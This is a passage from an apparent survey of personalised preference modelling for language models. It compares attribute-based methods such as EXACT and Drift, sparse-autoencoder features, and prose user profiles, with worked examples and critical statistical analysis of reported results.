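Using the nearest past prompt avoids mixing conflicting preferences, but each prediction then rests on a single choice. To see the cost, suppose a user cares about one attribute and a fifth of their choices are mistakes. Suppose also that the system has plenty of data and always finds past prompts of the right kind. These are the resulting accuracies:

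| What the system uses | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| All past choices, if the user's taste never changes | 80% |
| All past choices, if half the prompts call for the opposite | 50% |
| The nearest past choice | 68% |
| The majority of the three nearest past choices | 74% |

Under these assumptions, the nearest choice beats a single profile only if more than a fifth of prompts go against the user's main preference. Combining the three nearest choices would reduce the effect of mistakes, but EXACT uses only one.

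### The guarantee for greedy selection

A greedy search can miss the best set because some words work better together than their separate effects suggest. Suppose EXACT could choose only two words from three, and adding them to the prompt raised the chosen response's advantage in log-probability by these amounts:

| Words added | Gain |
| --- | --- |
| Concise | 2.0 |
| Formal | 1.5 |
| Analytic | 1.4 |
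| Concise, Formal | 2.4 |
| Concise, Analytic | 2.3 |
| Formal, Analytic | 3.0 |
| All three | 3.1 |

The greedy search starts with "Concise" and then adds "Formal", for a total gain of 2.4. The best pair, "Formal" and "Analytic", gains 3.0, so the search achieves 80% of the possible gain.

Yu and colleagues apply a known theorem to bound this loss. If $S$ is the greedy set, $S^*$ the best set of the same size and $F$ the gain, then

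$$F(S)\ \ge\ (1-e^{-\gamma})\,F(S^*).$$

The submodularity ratio $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. To calculate it, one divides the sum of what several words add separately by what they add together, for every possible starting set, and takes the smallest result. In the example, this occurs when "Concise" is already in the prompt. "Formal" then adds 0.4 and "Analytic" adds 0.3, but together they add 1.1, so $\gamma=0.7/1.1\approx0.64$. The theorem guarantees 47% of the best gain here, and even with $\gamma=1$ it guarantees only 63%.

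The theorem assumes weak submodularity, meaning that $\gamma$ is above zero, and monotonicity, meaning that adding a word never lowers the gain. Monotonicity is doubtful for words in a prompt. If the user chose a formal response, adding "Internet Slang" to "Formal" will probably reduce the gain. Yu and colleagues suggest adding a word only when it helps, but this doesn't restore the guarantee, because the proof needs monotonicity for sets that the search never builds, such as the best set combined with the words already chosen.

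A direct test on the Reddit summaries is more convincing. Yu and colleagues searched every set of three attributes and found that the greedy search achieved 91% to 97% of the best gain, depending on the model. The greedy search therefore works well, but it fits three attributes to a single comparison, so a set with a higher gain may better match chance features of that comparison without describing the user any better.

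### When retrieval by topic helps

A second theorem concerns prompts rather than preferences. Yu and colleagues assume that a user's prompts form clusters, one for each topic, and compare two ways of estimating the centre of a new prompt's cluster. Suppose household prompts lie around 0 on a line and family prompts around 10. Averaging equal numbers of both gives about 5, which is far from either centre, and collecting more prompts doesn't fix this. Assigning the new prompt to the right cluster and averaging only the prompts in that cluster gives an estimate close to 0 or 10.

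The theorem would hold equally for a user whose taste never changes, because it includes neither attributes nor choices. It analyses the average of a cluster, while EXACT retrieves one past prompt. The proof also requires the new prompt to lie close to its own cluster's centre. Yu and colleagues tie this closeness to the number of past prompts, but that number does not affect where a new prompt falls.

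Retrieval therefore helps only if a user has similar preferences for similar prompts, which may not be the case. In the CUPID example, two requests to revise a paper could be identical except for the co-author's name, yet call for opposite methods. *PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose et al., 2025) describes a user who wants technical terms in a medical answer when she is studying for an exam, but plain language when she is having a medical emergency.

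Conversely, prompts on different topics can call for the same attributes. In *PACIFIC* (2026), a language model answered questions using preferences that a user had expressed in other domains. Its accuracy rose from 46.25% to 82.5% when those preferences reflected the same personality trait as the question. The most informative past choice may therefore concern an unrelated subject, but EXACT would select the nearest choice instead.

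### Accuracy and win rates

Yu and colleagues compared EXACT with Drift and with a reward model trained separately for each user. These are the pairwise accuracies:

| Data and model | Drift | Reward model per user | EXACT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.96% | 54.78% | 66.62% |
| PRISM, Gemma-2-9B | 61.31% | 58.91% | 65.93% |
| PRISM, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.16% | 49.58% | 66.41% |
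| Reddit summaries, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.68% | 54.21% | 65.12% |
| Reddit summaries, Gemma-2-9B | 58.21% | 54.33% | 66.01% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5-7B | 55.63% | 60.75% | 60.28% |

EXACT beats Drift in every row, by 4.6 to 10.3 points. It also beats the simple baseline of putting past choices in the prompt, though by only 2.4 points on the Reddit summaries with Gemma. The per-user reward model beats EXACT once, by half a point, but that result is uncertain because Yu and colleagues report a different accuracy for EXACT, 60.75%, in a later test with the same data and model. One of the two figures is probably a copying error.

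EXACT's PRISM samples are as small as Drift's, and its reported spread of less than one point between draws is just as hard to explain. Both methods are tested on the same pairs, so the standard error of the difference between them depends on how often they disagree. If they disagree on 40% of the roughly 120 test pairs, that standard error is 5.7 points, and EXACT's 7.7-point lead with Llama could be chance. EXACT beats Drift in all six rows, which makes a real advantage more likely, but the rows for each dataset probably use the same users, so they aren't six independent results.

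Accuracy rose only modestly as Yu and colleagues increased the number of words from one to five, and then levelled off. They suggest that extra words are often redundant and that the prompt doesn't indicate which words matter most.

For writing, the language model judge preferred EXACT's summaries to the unmodified model's in 74% of comparisons with Llama, 78% with Gemma and 72% with Qwen. Drift won 66% to 69% of its comparisons, and the per-user reward model won 64% to 71%. Yu and colleagues report using 15 test prompts from each of ten users, which would give a standard error of about 3.6 points. But they also report choosing users with between 20 and 100 pairs and holding back a fifth of each user's pairs. A user would need at least 75 pairs to supply 15 test prompts, so the actual number of comparisons may be smaller.

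As with PReF, the win rates don't separate a personal fit from a style that most readers would prefer. It is also unclear which words the system used. Of the 18 words selected in six published examples, 12 are missing from the 42-word vocabulary, including "Enthusiastic", "Structured" and "Neutral". The search can't select a word that isn't on its list, so Yu and colleagues either used another list or wrote the examples as illustrations. In the one example that uses only listed words, the user asks whether anyone is hiding UFO sightings. The selected attributes include "Concise", but the preferred response has 26 words and the rejected one has 20.

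None of the baselines uses a learned user embedding. They all learn from only one user's pairs, while a method such as VPL or PReF would also learn from other users' choices. The results are therefore evidence about how best to use named attributes, but they don't test whether named attributes predict better than embeddings.

### The test without retrieval

Yu and colleagues measured what retrieval contributes by using the same three words for all of a user's test prompts. On the Reddit summaries, accuracy fell from 65.12% to 57.43% with Llama, from 66.01% to 57.21% with Gemma, and from 60.75% to 54.23% with Qwen. They attribute the drop to preferences that change with the topic.

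The drop may also come from how the fixed set was chosen. The paper describes it as the set with the highest score on the training data. If this means the highest score on any single pair, the fixed set fits one extreme comparison and summarizes the user poorly. A fairer baseline would use the three words with the best average score over all the user's pairs. Another useful control would be to retrieve a random past prompt, which would keep everything about EXACT except the topic match.

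The way the data is split could also favour retrieval. Yu and colleagues describe splitting each user's pairs at random, and note that PRISM may repeat a prompt with different responses. The same prompt can then appear in both the training and test sets. Suppose Ana preferred one response to three others on the same prompt. If two of those pairs are in the training set and the third is in the test set, EXACT retrieves words that it fitted to the same prompt and preferred response. It would predict the test choice well even if Ana's taste never varied between topics, and it would lose this advantage without retrieval. Putting all the pairs for a prompt in the same set would prevent this.

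Yu and colleagues also examine three users. For each user, every test prompt matched one of only two past prompts, and the attribute sets stored for those two prompts differed. One user had "Creative, Vivid, Exclamatory" for one prompt and "Humor, Easy, Old-fashioned" for the other. They conclude that the user's preferences depend on the topic. But the search chooses from 11,480 sets to fit a single pair, so it will usually find different sets for different pairs even if the user's preferences have not changed.

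### Which attributes matter for a task

PrefDisco separates what a user wants on an attribute from how much the attribute matters for the task in hand. For each person and problem, the profile lists the relevant attributes, with a value $v_a$ for what the person wants and a weight $w_a$ for its importance. A language model grades how well a response $y$ meets each value, on a scale up to 5, and the total is

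$$\text{alignment}(y)=\sum_a w_a\,g_a(y,v_a),\qquad \sum_a w_a=1.$$

Suppose two patients both want empathy and plain language, but the first gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the second gives them weights of 0.3 and 0.7. A response rated 5 for empathy and 2 for plain language scores 4.1 for the first patient and 2.9 for the second. Each patient's weights are a profile of target levels, but specific to one problem.

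Li and colleagues created 10,000 such cases from 100 simulated people and ten existing benchmarks, covering subjects from mathematics to social reasoning. They tested 21 models in three conditions: answering without personalising, asking the simulated user up to five questions before answering, and receiving the full profile.

In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and benchmark (29.0%), responses written after asking the user questions fit the user worse than generic responses did. Each combination's result is an average, so the share of individual responses that got worse may differ. The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better.

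Personalising also made the answers less accurate. Models answered 65.2% of problems correctly without it, 61.8% with the full profile and 60.1% when they had to ask about the user's preferences. Models with the full profile didn't need to ask, so following the preferences must itself have interfered with solving the problems. The loss was largest on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, at 12.1 points, while accuracy on a test of common sense rose by 5.4 points. Yu and colleagues didn't measure whether EXACT's added words make answers less correct. Three words should interfere less than a long PrefDisco profile. One published example lists 23 attributes for a 70-year-old flower arranger who asks about a percentage problem, including gardening analogies and patience with repetition. No attribute has a weight above 5.4%, so the profile barely shows which ones matter most.

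A language model decided which attributes were relevant, a judgment that people found difficult. Three graduate students judged 400 combinations of attribute and scenario, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.463, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they marked the attribute as relevant in about half the combinations, that kappa means two annotators agreed about 73% of the time.

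Li and colleagues also report that the average annotator matched the majority 61.5% of the time. This is impossible, because when three people answer a yes-or-no question, at least two of them match the majority, so the average must be at least 66.7%. The figure may instead compare the language model's labels with the majority. In that case, the model did only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing, and many of the attributes it labeled relevant would not seem relevant to people.

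People agree much more on whether a particular stored preference applies than on which attributes matter. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators judged whether a preference applied in each of 400 situations, and they agreed 99.25% of the time. The situations came in controlled pairs that the researchers had revised, so they were probably clearer than ordinary requests. Still, judging whether "no small talk" applies to an email seems easier than listing every attribute that matters for it.

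EXACT adds three words to every prompt without checking whether the stored preference applies, even if the nearest past prompt has little in common with the new one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offers evidence that this can do harm. Its 87 participants compared responses to their own past queries, written with and without access to stored information about them. When the model was encouraged to use that information wherever possible, participants preferred the personalised response 34.6% of the time and the ordinary one 49.3%. When the model was told to use it only where it would meaningfully improve the answer, the figures were 43.3% and 40.6%. The stored information included facts and events as well as preferences, so the effect of three style words may be smaller. A designer could still set a minimum similarity below which EXACT leaves the prompt unchanged.

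## Readable profiles without a predefined list of attributes

Drift and EXACT can describe a user only in words that somebody chose beforehand. None of their 42 words describes whether an answer comes as a bulleted list or in paragraphs, although people's preferences on this differ sharply. Without a fixed list, a system can either search a dataset for regular differences between responses and have a language model name them afterwards, or describe the user in prose. Searching can find features that no designer thought of, but the language model may name them wrongly. A prose description can express almost any preference, so it can also give an explanation, right or wrong, for almost any choice.

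### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. It works like this:

1. The encoder takes a vector and computes a strength for every direction in the dictionary.
2. It keeps the few largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results.
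4. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions so that this sum comes as close as possible to the original vector.

If $x$ is the vector, $z$ the list of strengths and $b$ a learned offset, this is

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b,$$

and training minimises $\|x-\hat x\|^2$. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions.

Ignoring the offset, suppose the vector is $(1.8,2.4)$. If the dictionary contains only the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the autoencoder needs both, at strengths 1.8 and 2.4. If the dictionary also contains $(0.6,0.8)$, the autoencoder can reproduce the vector exactly with that direction alone, at a strength of 3. When many vectors in the data point this way, training tends to put a dictionary direction there.

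Pairwise feedback can't determine which axes an embedding should use. The extra assumption that only a few directions are active narrows the options. This is plausible for responses, which usually differ in a few noticeable ways, but the autoencoder produces a dictionary whether or not the assumption holds.

### Features found in feedback datasets

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applies this to pairwise feedback with a method called WIMHF. The method embeds the text of both responses in a pair, subtracts one embedding from the other and trains an autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder learns 32 directions, of which about four are active for any pair. To name a direction, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which that direction is strongly active and describes how the two responses differ. A logistic regression then estimates how much each direction changes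 a response's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

The autoencoder is not given which response won, so its features describe how the responses in a dataset differ, and this limits which preferences the dataset can measure. If the two responses in every pair were equally funny, for example, no number of choices would reveal who likes humour. In PRISM, responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. They differ more in content in Community Alignment, where a single model was prompted for four responses with diverse values.

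Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, after removing questions with a correct answer. These are some of the features they found:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena, a site where visitors compare models | Refuses the request | −31% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14% |
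| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7% |

They measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser, where guessing gives 0.5. The features reached 0.672 on average and a fine-tuned reward model reached 0.766, so a few readable features recovered about two thirds of the reward model's gain over guessing. The features also recovered 84% of the gain from the full text embeddings, so most of the shortfall was already present in the embeddings before the autoencoder simplified them.

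For personalisation, Movva and colleagues estimated separate feature weights for each annotator in Community Alignment. Annotators differed most on the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists, where the weights had a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next feature. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

Movva and colleagues then personalised this one weight for annotators who had rated many conversations. They started each annotator's weight at the average for other people and adjusted it using up to 16 of the annotator's own conversations. With 16 conversations, AUC on the annotator's remaining conversations rose by 1.1%. The gain is small, but it comes from a single feature that neither Drift's vocabulary nor PrefPalette's contains. They restricted personalisation to formatting because tailoring political content could create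 echo chambers, and they accept that uninterpretable methods may produce larger gains.

### A reward model with readable inputs

WIMHF explains choices after people have made them. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the features into the reward model itself, which they call SARM. They train an autoencoder on the internal activations of a Llama-3 model, taken halfway through its layers at the last token of each sentence. They then remove the later layers and compute the reward as a weighted sum of the feature strengths:

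$$r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,z_i.$$

The largest version has a dictionary of 65,536 directions, with 192 active at a time. This version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3 and the other models in the comparison. Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised one lowered the score to 68.4.

Because the reward is a sum, a developer can change one preference by changing one weight. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of a safety feature by a constant, rewards for safe answers to safety prompts rose, while rewards for other responses hardly changed. The same edit could in principle adapt the model to one person, but SARM has one set of weights for everybody. Twenty pairs can't determine 65,536 weights, so a designer would have to pick a few to personalise, as Movva and colleagues did.

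*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses only 256 directions, each selected because it is active more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones, or the reverse. This needs less than 1% of the usual number of trainable parameters. But a small neural network combines the 256 values, so the effect of one direction can depend on the others, and a developer can't read that effect from a single weight.

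### Decomposing an existing user embedding

Both of these approaches find features of responses. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, look for features of users instead, by decomposing embeddings from recommender systems. They assume that each person's behaviour mixes a few common patterns, such as shopping for a dog or for a garden, so that

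$$u\approx\sum_k w_k\,d_k,$$

where $d_k$ is the average embedding of behaviour that follows pattern $k$ and $w_k$ is the pattern's share of the user's behaviour. If dog purchases average $(2,0)$ and garden purchases average $(0,3)$, a user who buys 70% for the dog and 30% for the garden has the embedding $(1.4,0.9)$. The autoencoder has to recover both the directions and the shares from such embeddings alone.

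To test the autoencoder against known answers, Kozaczuk and colleagues created 100,000 fictional shoppers from 75 patterns and had Claude Sonnet 4 write their purchase histories. On embeddings from a trained recommender network, the autoencoder found close matches for 73 of the 75 directions. It was less accurate on users' shares, where the cosine similarity between recovered and true values averaged 0.58, compared with 0.78 for a linear method fitted to the true answers. The shares matter more than the directions for a profile because they describe the individual.

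The autoencoder also tended to split one pattern into several features. In a version of the test with simpler embeddings, the median correlation between a feature and its best-matching pattern was about 0.35, and merging similar features raised it to about 0.70. Without merging, a dog owner's profile might contain three entries about dogs, each with a modest weight.

Kozaczuk and colleagues used the named features to search purchase records from about 5,000 Americans for people who had recently become parents or moved home. Such people were 5.3 times as common among the top results as among all users. The figure was 2.1 times for a search over text summaries of the purchases and 4.3 times for K-means, a standard clustering method. On film ratings, K-means ranked users about as well as the autoencoder. Kozaczuk and colleagues warn that a searchable embedding also makes it easier to infer sensitive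 facts, and becoming a parent is an example.

All of this concerns purchases and film ratings. To apply the method to preferences about model responses, researchers would first need embeddings that capture those preferences for enough people. PRISM has fewer than a third as many users as the shopping data.

### Names given after training

Each feature's name is a language model's guess at what a set of examples has in common, and some names don't fit all the examples. GPT-4o summarised one SARM feature as ethical considerations, but the published examples include a polite offer to answer further questions. The examples for a feature about derogatory and offensive content include advice to live frugally and use aliases. Zhang and colleagues also keep training the language model's layers beneath the frozen encoder, so the encoder no longer receives the activations it was trained to decompose.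 They rightly name the features after this step, but the features may be less distinct than they were in the original autoencoder.

Movva and colleagues test each name by having a second language model, using only the name, mark which response in each of 300 new pairs shows the feature more. They keep the name if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's strength. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, which would account for only 3% of the variation in the feature. The test removes names unrelated to the feature, but vague names can also pass. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions incomplete and a starting point for looking at the data.

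They also compared the features with the reasons annotators had written for their choices. A language model judged that at least one active feature matched the reason in 60.4% of 5,000 cases. The rate was 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features, so many of the matches would have occurred by chance.

A stronger test is to act on a feature's name and check for the expected result. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2% on a safety test, compared with 8.9% without the correction and 25% for random guessing. The feature therefore identifies pairs in which visitors rejected a safe refusal.

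An attribute can be named accurately and still suggest the wrong reason for a choice. In Community Alignment, sustainability had a strong negative effect on whether a response was preferred, yet 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading the pairs, Movva and colleagues concluded that people rejected these responses because sustainability was irrelevant to the question. A profile that recorded "dislikes sustainability" would therefore misdescribe the person, even though it named the right feature.

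### A plausible reason for either choice

Prose profiles face this problem from the start, because they are meant to state reasons. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) show how easily a language model can supply reasons. For each pair of responses, they asked a model for a one-sentence persona of someone who would prefer the chosen response and another of someone who would prefer the rejected one. In one example, a user asks whether brownies are suitable for a school cake drive. The chosen response is a plain yes, and its persona is someone who values simplicity. The rejected response adds that the brownies may need individual packaging, and its persona is a practical person who wants such details.

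GPT-4o checked each persona by picking the response that the persona fitted. For personas written by Llama-3.1-405B, GPT-4o picked the intended response 91% of the time, and its accuracy was only about 6 percentage points lower for rejected responses than for chosen ones. A doctoral student who rated 80 personas found both kinds plausible but thought those for rejected responses would apply to fewer people.

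Balepur and colleagues use the personas as training data, so that a model learns to serve people with uncommon wishes as well as those with typical ones. Ten people wrote their own personas and found that the resulting model followed those personas better than a model trained on the same pairs without personas. Inferring a profile this way is risky, however, because a model that can justify either choice almost equally well will find a convincing reason for whatever Ana does. That reason is weak evidence about her until it has predicted other choices she makes.

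### Reasons that must predict

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, build that check into their method. SynthesizeMe works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a prompt and two responses, guesses which one the user preferred and gives a reason. It has no information about the user yet.
2. The system discards reasons that led to a wrong guess. It does this for ten random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the set of reasons that best helps to predict choices it has held back.
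3. The language model turns these reasons into a short persona.
4. With the persona in the prompt, the system searches in the same way for the user's most informative past choices and adds them as examples.

The check is less reliable when it rests on fewer choices. If a user has two held-back pairs, a useless set of reasons will predict both correctly by chance a quarter of the time, and at least one of ten useless sets will do so 94% of the time. The users in Ryan and colleagues' data from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) had a median of seven pairs each.

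The comparison covers 131 Chatbot Arena users and about 720 PRISM users. Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five language model judges disagreed strongly, which makes the test hard. These are the pairwise accuracies with Llama-3.1-8B. GPO is another method that predicts from embeddings of a user's earlier choices.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model judge, no user information | 53.7% | 52.8% |
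| SynthesizeMe, persona and examples | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| GPO | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| Fine-tuned reward model, no user information | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| The same reward model with persona and examples | 69.7% | 62.7% |

SynthesizeMe leads the three embedding methods on Chatbot Arena, but the margins of error are 4 to 6 points. On PRISM the margins are under 2 points, so VPL's 3-point lead is more reliable. An ordinary reward model beats all of these methods without any information about the user, although it was also trained on the unfiltered datasets. Adding personas and examples to that reward model made no clear difference.

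Much of SynthesizeMe's gain comes from the examples of a user's choices rather than the persona that summarises them. With a 70-billion-parameter model on Chatbot Arena, accuracy was 56.7% without user information, 53.7% with only the persona, and 62.0% with the examples, whether or not the persona was included. The persona did help the 8-billion-parameter model, raising accuracy from 53.7% to 59.2% when the larger model had supplied the instructions for writing it. Given these mixed results, it is uncertain whether a persona alone can replace the user's choices.

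Ryan and colleagues also compared the personas with statements PRISM users had written about their wishes. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether a persona and a statement came from the same person. It rated 56.1% of the correct pairings and about 46% of random ones as strong matches, so the personas contain some personal information, but many also fit other users. When the researchers grouped the Chatbot Arena personas by theme, the largest groups were about analytical depth and structured information, and others were about concision, creativity and humour. Several of these themes are already in Drift's vocabulary, so writing personas without a predefined list doesn't guarantee unusual profiles.

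### Keeping several explanations

SynthesizeMe commits to one persona. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*, keep five competing descriptions of the user, each with a weight. After every choice, a language model scores the available responses under each description, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores into a probability for the response the user picked. Each description's weight is then multiplied by that probability:

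$$w_k^{\text{new}}\ \propto\ w_k\,P(\text{choice}\mid h_k).$$

Suppose two descriptions of Ana, "wants short answers" and "wants practical steps", start with equal weight. She then picks a long response with clear steps over a short, vague one. If the long response scores 2 points lower than the short one under the first description and 2 points higher under the second, her choice has a probability of 0.12 under the first and 0.88 under the second. These probabilities become the new weights. Later choices can raise the first description's weight again, which isn't possible for descriptions that UserAlign has discarded.

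Between choices, the language model revises the descriptions. When a few descriptions hold most of the weight, HyperTrace copies those, merges near-duplicates and fills the freed slots with new descriptions of other qualities. At the end of a conversation, it stores the descriptions with topic labels, so that a preference about recipes need not apply to code. A filter skips choices that reveal little about the user's preferences, such as those after a greeting. In PRISM, it skipped 49% of turns.

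Shen and colleagues tested this on 50 PRISM users. After 20 turns, HyperTrace predicted 61.4% of choices correctly, while the best rival, which keeps a running list of notes about the user, predicted 54.4%. The 50 users had 1,206 turns, and only about 200 came after the twentieth, so each figure has a standard error of about 3.4 points and the lead could be partly chance. HyperTrace's accuracy after 20 turns was 22 points higher than on the first turn, but PRISM's later turns offer fewer responses to choose from, which makes the choices easier to guess.

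Without the filter, accuracy fell to 50.5%, the largest drop from removing any one component. That fits the earlier estimate that many recorded choices are noise. When Shen and colleagues withheld 80% of the users' choices, the accuracy of a cheaper version of HyperTrace fell only from 58.8% to 55.7%. Either a few choices are enough, or much of the accuracy doesn't depend on the individual user. The full version costs about 2.8 cents per turn with GPT-5, while adding a row to Drift's sum costs almost nothing.

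In one privacy failure, a simulated user asked HyperTrace not to remember their reading of African literary classics. It recorded the restriction but also stored that the user enjoyed discussing postcolonial literature, which reveals much of the same information. Deleting a fact from a prose profile is harder than setting a weight to zero because prose can imply the fact in many ways.

### Text that moves between models

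A user embedding works only with the model that learned to use it. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) argue for prose profiles because any language model can read them. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model, AlignXplore+, to write such profiles. For the first training stage, a language model wrote several summaries of a user's history, each meant to predict a particular later choice. The researchers discarded summaries that failed to predict that choice and merged the rest. In the second stage, the model received a reward equal to the probability that a separate reader model assigned to the user's actual choice after reading the profile. It was also rewarded for writing early profiles that were a good basis for later updates.

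On nine benchmarks, predictions from these profiles averaged 75.1% accuracy, compared with 72.1% for profiles from the same model without the extra training. The profiles also worked when other models read them. GPT-OSS-20B chose between responses with 75.7% accuracy on datasets that weren't part of the training, compared with 73.6% when it used profiles from the model without the extra training. The small gap suggests that profiles work across models mainly because they are text, and that the extra training helps a little.

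Profiles transferred less reliably between activities. Profiles built from choices between responses predicted news clicks with 74.9% accuracy, but profiles built from news clicks predicted choices between responses with 51.1% accuracy, which is close to guessing. Clicked headlines probably contain little information about how someone likes answers to be written. Liu and colleagues also had to build these cases from existing datasets, so the results don't show how well a profile works when a real person moves from one service to another.

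Compressing a history into prose also loses detail. On film recommendations, a model that read the whole history scored 97.9%, compared with 75.8% for AlignXplore+. On choosing between responses in the AlignX dataset, AlignXplore+ did better, scoring 75.0% compared with 66.3%. A summary such as "likes science fiction" drops the individual titles that help predict the next film, but it may keep what matters for style.

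### A user whose preference isn't on the list

Suppose a third user, Carla, likes explanations that give an example before the general rule. None of Drift's 42 words describes this preference, so she might get a positive weight on "Vivid", much as the pharmacist got one on "Analytic".

WIMHF's 32 directions cover only common differences. They might include one for concrete examples, and Carla's weight on it would be positive. But two responses that give the same example and rule in different orders probably have similar embeddings, so the autoencoder would have little difference to learn from. SARM's much larger dictionary might contain a feature for the order, but somebody would have to find it among 65,536 features and estimate Carla's weight on it. Decomposing her user embedding would help only if the embedding already reflected her preference about the order and enough other users shared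 it.

After reading a single pair of responses, a language model could write "wants an example first" without data from other users, but it could just as easily write "wants a friendly tone". Suppose six of Carla's pairs differ in whether the example comes first, and she picks the example-first response every time. A description unrelated to her choices would have a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six. If each description applies to six pairs, testing 42 words gives 0.7 false matches on average, while testing 1,000 free-form descriptions gives about 16. SynthesizeMe could therefore choose the wrong description. HyperTrace could keep both "wants an example first" and "wants a friendly tone" until Carla chose between a dry response that starts with an example and a friendly one that starts with the rule.

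Once the right sentence is in Carla's profile, another model can follow it, as Liu and colleagues propose. None of these methods can infer her preference about order if no pair in her feedback differs in order. She could still write the sentence into a prose profile herself, though she couldn't add a direction to an autoencoder's dictionary.

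## Does readability cost predictive accuracy?

The main argument that readability must reduce accuracy is that a list of named attributes covers only some preferences, while a learned embedding can in principle capture any pattern in people's choices. For example, Carla's preference for examples before rules isn't on Drift's list, so Drift can't represent it, however many pairs she judges. The usual reply is that a short list has fewer weights to estimate, so the errors are smaller when a person has given little feedback.

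### Approximation error and estimation error

Approximation error is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and estimation error is the error that comes from having too little data. In linear regression, estimating $k$ weights from $n$ examples adds an average squared error of about $k/n$ times the noise variance when $n$ is well above $k$.

As an invented example, suppose five named attributes miss part of a user's taste, which costs an error of 0.3 however much feedback arrives. A second model fits 50 numbers to this one user and can express the whole taste. If the noise has a variance of 1, the two errors are

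$$E_{\text{attributes}}(n)=0.3+\frac{5}{n},\qquad E_{50}(n)=\frac{50}{n}.$$

| Pairs from the user | Five attributes | 50-number model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.55 | 2.50 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 150 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The lines cross where $45/n=0.3$, at 150 pairs. A typical PRISM user supplies only about 20, and the attributes do much better there. The figure of 2.50 is too high, because 20 pairs can't determine 50 numbers and a designer would add a penalty that keeps them small. The penalty reduces the estimation error but adds some approximation error, because it prevents the model from representing strong or unusual tastes.

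The crossing point depends heavily on how much the list misses. If the missing part added 0.05 to the error instead of 0.3, the attributes would stay ahead until 900 pairs. The crossing point also depends on the list's length. With 41 attributes and the same 0.3, the lead would end after 30 pairs, since $0.3+41/n=50/n$ at $n=30$. The attributes' advantage with scarce data therefore comes from having few weights, and naming them does not reduce estimation error.

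Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, give an idea of how large estimation error can be with real users. They ranked up to 20 language models separately for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times on Chatbot Arena. The personal rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of 0.04 under the Bradley-Terry model and 0.43 under Elo ratings, which start equal and move a little after each vote. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that people's preferences differ greatly from the average, but much of the disagreement could be noise, which the Bradley-Terry fit does less to limit than Elo. Both methods used the same votes, and each person had asked only 59 different questions on average, so each model appeared about six times per person.

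### Embeddings with few numbers per user

The crossing example compares attributes with a model that learns 50 numbers from one person alone. Most of the embedding methods described earlier don't work this way. LoRe, PAL and PReF learn shared reward functions from everybody and then fit a short list of weights for each user. If such an embedding has five numbers, its error is

$$E_{\text{embedding}}(n)=b+\frac{5}{n},$$

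where $b$ is the error in the shared functions. The attributes' error is $0.3+5/n$, so the estimation terms cancel and the lines never cross. If $b$ is 0.1, the embedding is better for a user with ten pairs and for a user with ten thousand. If $b$ is 0.5, the attributes are always better.

The comparison therefore depends on the quality of the features. A fixed list doesn't have to be learned from other users' data, but its designer may have chosen the wrong features. Learning the features can uncover preferences that nobody thought of, but it requires enough suitable data, which Shenfeld and colleagues found hard to get. In most datasets, no two users judge the same pair of responses, and they say that this leaves the learning problem ill-posed, without a well-determined answer. They therefore ran many of PReF's experiments on simulated users. In one simulated dataset, GPT-4 named each learned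 reward function based on the responses that the function scored highest and lowest. The names closely resembled the attributes used to create the data, so in that case PReF used its feedback to rediscover a list that a designer could have written down.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, measured how much the personal numbers add on real data. They start from LoRe's formula but split each user's weights into a part common to everybody and a personal part:

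$$r_u(x,y)=e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w+\delta_u).$$

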